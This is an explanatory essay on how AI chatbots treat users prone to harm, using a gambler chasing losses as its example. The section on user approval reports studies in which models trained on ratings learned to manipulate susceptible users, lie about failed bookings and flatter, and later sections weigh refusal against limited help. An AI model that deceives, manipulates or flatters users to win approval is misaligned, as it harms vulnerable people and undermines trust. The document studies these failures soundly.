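Outcomes also can't be the only standard. If they were, a lie that kept the man from betting would count as helpful, and it would count as an improvement if someone gave up a £20 bet that he enjoyed and could afford.

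### What models learn from users' approval

User ratings cost developers almost nothing to collect, which makes them tempting to train on. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects by repeatedly training Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users confided in the chatbot as they might in a therapist, for example about being tempted to take drugs. The model behaved well at first, but when all of these users rewarded encouragement, it learned within a few rounds to encourage them.

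The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible in this way. The model learned to encourage those users while giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else. Their background information described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model still learned to target them when the researchers removed that description. Someone who checked 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible users.

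Safeguards helped only partly. Even when safety datasets made up as much as 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour fell only slightly, though the model did better on standard tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But in one where the chatbot had learned to lie about failed travel bookings, the filter led it to talk users out of booking instead.

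These users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how often commercial models learn such behaviour. It also gave the model clues about who was susceptible. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined what happens without those clues. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the emotional reactions of simulated users, and varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes, half of them by people the Reddit community had judged to be at fault.

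Before training, the model cleared about 34% of at-fault posters of blame. Training without validation-seekers left that figure unchanged, but each ten-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by three to four points. The model still distinguished the two groups as well as before, but it was more likely to side with anyone. Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection, since the figure rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked for it and 13 points for those who didn't.

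When the simulated users' wishes were visible during training, the model behaved much more like the one in the 2024 experiment. It sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter with most other people. Detecting users who are prone to harm can therefore backfire if the model is trained to win users' approval. A model that recognises a man chasing his losses might learn to give him the encouragement he wants, while one that doesn't might become more encouraging to everybody.

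Heavy users can also have a disproportionate influence on training. If three users out of 100 ask for tips 30 times a week and the rest ask once, the three account for 48% of the conversations. If all users rate the same share of their conversations, the three also supply 48% of the ratings. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers check and report the mix of users, and suggest adding some users who reward the model for challenging them.

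Similar problems seem to occur outside simulations. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering. OpenAI later said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this new signal had weakened the main one keeping flattery in check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people preferred flattering models and trusted them more. It also cites a study of real conversations with Claude in which users gave favourable ratings to exchanges that left their beliefs, values or actions less in line with reality.

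Newer models may resist this pressure better. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of 17 models in which training to follow human preferences increased flattery and agreement, while larger size and reasoning training made models more resistant. It also describes research in which rephrasing a statement as a question reduced agreement more than an explicit instruction did. A bettor may therefore get a franker answer by asking "Will the home team win?" than by saying "I'm sure the home team will win, but be honest."

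Acting on ordinary user feedback can also remove cautions that only a few users need. OpenAI said in its *Model Release Notes* that it updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to give fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends, and that the changes reflected user feedback. Most people probably benefit from this, and most who ask about odds don't need a warning about chasing losses. Approval ratings alone wouldn't show how much that warning mattered to those who do.

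### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents describing how their models should behave, and use them in training. The table compares *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) with the October version of the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025).

| Issue | Anthropic, January 2026 | OpenAI, 27 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | Consider users' long-term interests as well as their immediate wishes | Push back politely when a request goes against the user's interests |
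| Reliance | Accept reliance that users would endorse on reflection | Support users' ties to other people, and don't make their decisions for them |
| Autonomy | Generally favour autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the user | Maximise autonomy where this is safe and feasible |
| Refusal | Tell users what the model won't help with, so they can look elsewhere | Refuse only when the rules require it |
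| Covertly reduced effort | Never present a weaker answer as the model's best | Don't mislead users by quietly applying hidden instructions, unless these are marked confidential |

Neither document makes the user's immediate approval the target. Anthropic's test for reliance is close to whether the user would approve on reflection, while OpenAI tells the model to raise its objections and then respect the user's final decision. Both would let an adult make an ordinary losing bet. The exception for confidential instructions gives businesses that build on OpenAI's models more freedom to limit an answer without telling the user, though OpenAI treats lying as a last resort.

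Anthropic asks its model to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best response for the whole group, but doesn't give a formula for weighing a large harm to a few against a small benefit to many. OpenAI tells its model to assume by default that the user has the goals of "an average, reasonable human being". That assumption suits most questions about odds, but the man trying to recover £200 has given the model a reason to drop it.

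Two of OpenAI's examples show what an assistant might do instead. In one, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels incredible and wants a flight to Iceland the next day. The approved answer suggests rest and talking to someone, and doesn't search for flights. In the other, a user asks whether to buy a company's shares. The approved answer says that most people do better with broad index funds, then offers to set out the case for and against the shares. OpenAI marks a bare refusal as wrong, although businesses using its models can change this rule.

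OpenAI has since updated the Model Spec. In December 2025 it added rules for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should not take part in dangerous activities or substance misuse. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A user who asks "Which bets will win back what I lost?" is relying on such a premise, that these bets exist.

OpenAI's separate usage policies, in the version that took effect on 29 October 2025, prohibit customers from using its products for real-money gambling. They also prohibit using the products for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

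Written rules don't guarantee how a model will behave. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude’s new constitution* that the model's answers may not always match the document, and OpenAI says much the same about the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI built to measure how well its models comply.

A few laws apply directly to chatbots. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if this materially distorts their behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers effects as well as aims, so a company could break it unintentionally if its model learned to target indebted bettors. The Act doesn't list gambling addiction as a vulnerability. In California, a law in force since January 2026 forbids AI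 products from implying that their health advice comes from a licensed professional, but it doesn't ban the advice itself.

### Counting a large loss to a few people

A developer that measures outcomes still has to decide how to combine them. In the table, Assistant A gives tips to anyone who asks. Assistant B asks for a spending limit first and declines to help people chase losses. The amounts show how each assistant changes 100 users' finances compared with having no chatbot.

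| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 97 other users | Gains £10 | Gains £3 |
| Each of 3 users prone to harm | Loses £200 | Loses £20 |
| Simple average | +£3.70 | +£2.31 |
| Average with the three users' losses counted double | −£2.30 | +£1.71 |
| Cap of £50 on any group's average loss | Fails | Passes |

Assistant A ranks higher on the simple average. The ranking reverses under the cap, or if the developer weights the three users' losses by more than about 1.26.

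A simple average counts every pound equally, but losing £200 does more damage to someone who needs it for rent. *Prioritarian* philosophers give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Their approach fits this case but leaves the size of the weight open. At a weight of five, even Assistant B does worse than refusing everyone, if refused users lose nothing elsewhere. Refusing everyone would mean that the 97 others give up £291 between them to save the three £60.

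A developer can give vulnerable users extra weight without the chatbot having to identify them in live conversations, which it often can't do reliably. The developer could recruit volunteers with gambling problems and test the assistants with them. It could also give extra weight to large losses instead of to particular people. If every pound lost beyond the first £50 counts double, Assistant A averages −£0.80 and Assistant B stays at +£2.31, regardless of who loses the money.

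A cap protects a small group however large the benefits to everyone else, but that protection depends on how the developer defines the group. Suppose the three users are young men, and the developer measures losses for all 20 young men among the 100. With Assistant A, the other 17 gain £10 each, so the group's average loss is only £21.50 and stays under the £50 cap, even though the three lose as much as before.

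The best method may depend on the harm. Most people can recover from a £5 loss, so an average that gives extra weight to large losses seems reasonable for small bets and trades. But treating many people's headaches slightly better can't compensate someone who dies or is permanently injured by a wrong dose. For medicines, a developer might first limit the risk of severe harm to any group, then choose the most useful assistant within that limit. The limit can't be zero, because someone who is refused an answer might guess a harmful dose.

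### Which safeguards have worked?

Assistant B could use spending limits as a safeguard, but asking people to choose their own may not be enough. In 2019 Ekaterina Ivanova, Kristoffer Magnusson and Per Carlbring reported a trial in which they prompted a random selection of 4,328 Finnish online gambling customers to set a deposit limit. Prompted customers were more likely to set one, but the prompts did not significantly reduce their net losses over 90 days. People could choose limits too high to restrain their spending, or change the limits later.

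An AI agent that places bets can enforce a spending limit, which a chatbot that only gives tips can't do. OpenAI tells its agents to work within an agreed scope, which can include a maximum cost, and not to exceed that scope even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. But the user can still raise the maximum at any time. British gambling operators must wait 24 hours before raising a customer's deposit limit, and an agent could follow the same rule. Fixing the size of each bet may also help, since the language models in the slot-machine experiment went bankrupt far less often when they couldn't change their stakes.

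Advice on whether to act at all has better evidence behind it, since access to a cautious chatbot reduced prescriptions in the Chinese hospital trial. The effect on betting could differ, because nobody has to approve a bet the way a doctor approves a prescription. But such advice takes only a few seconds to read for a user who has already thought about whether to act.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation.

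Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A developer that trained or selected its products by users' immediate approval would therefore tend to remove the designs that worked best. The designs also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than those who don't, so an improvement in the average could hide a much smaller benefit for the users who most needed it.

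Mitchell and colleagues also want developers to add pauses at important moments, but they warn that people who supervise AI agents can develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention when they are frequently asked for permission. A betting assistant might therefore do better to interrupt when someone doubles his usual stake than before every £5 bet.

Stating uncertainty can help, depending on the wording. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this with 404 people who answered medical questions with an AI's help. When the AI's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately, though some still followed its wrong answers. Poorly designed warnings can have the opposite effect, as the experiment with marked words showed. For betting, telling users plainly that the bet loses money on average may matter more than stating uncertainty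 about the winner.

Referral seems to work best when someone contacts the person. In 2019 Jakob Jonsson and colleagues reported a trial among the heaviest spenders at Norway's state gambling company, with about 1,000 people in each group. Over the next 12 weeks, expected losses fell by about 29% among those the company tried to phone about their gambling, 15% among those it wrote to and 3% among those it did not contact. The calls included a discussion of how much each person had spent, which users don't get from a chatbot that only adds a helpline number to its answer. A chatbot could offer to arrange a call, but the call could happen only if the user agreed and the company behind the chatbot had a service to refer them to.

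### Where do refused users go?

Refusal is the easiest safeguard to test in a conversation because graders can spot it immediately. But they don't find out whether the user then went to bed, asked a friend or opened another chatbot.

The ChatGPT outages come close to a natural experiment on refusal. The 6% fall in private investors' trading suggests they did not immediately replace all the help they had lost. But the outages were short, and users knew the service would return. A lasting refusal gives users more reason to find another source. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found a significant increase in the use of tools for bypassing blocks after Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked in the country in 2023.

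Switching is even easier when other chatbots will answer. If one of the seven chatbots in the Investigate Europe test had refused to name casinos outside Britain's self-exclusion scheme, a determined user could have got a list from any of the other six within a minute. The refusal might still have stopped someone who was hesitating, and refusals may do the most good for such users.

To compare refusal with limited help, suppose 100 people ask a chatbot how to win back £200. It explains the odds and offers to help only with bets of up to £20. Sixty people stop, 32 stake £20 and lose an average of £1 each, and eight stake £200 on the chatbot's picks and lose an average of £10 each. The total expected loss is £112. Suppose instead that the chatbot refuses, and that those who then go to a tipster stake £200 and lose an average of £30 each. Refusing is better only if fewer than four of the 100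 go to the tipster.

With other figures, refusal could easily be the better choice. If limited help persuaded 20 people to stake £200 when a refusal would have led almost everyone to go to bed, the chatbot should refuse.

In September 2025, OpenAI updated the Model Spec's refusal style to *safe completion*, in which the model gives whatever help it safely can and is open about the limits. For the man who has lost £200, the model might decline to pick a bet, explain why no bet will reliably win the money back, and offer to help him block gambling sites. If he wanted a bet, he may give the answer a thumbs-down.
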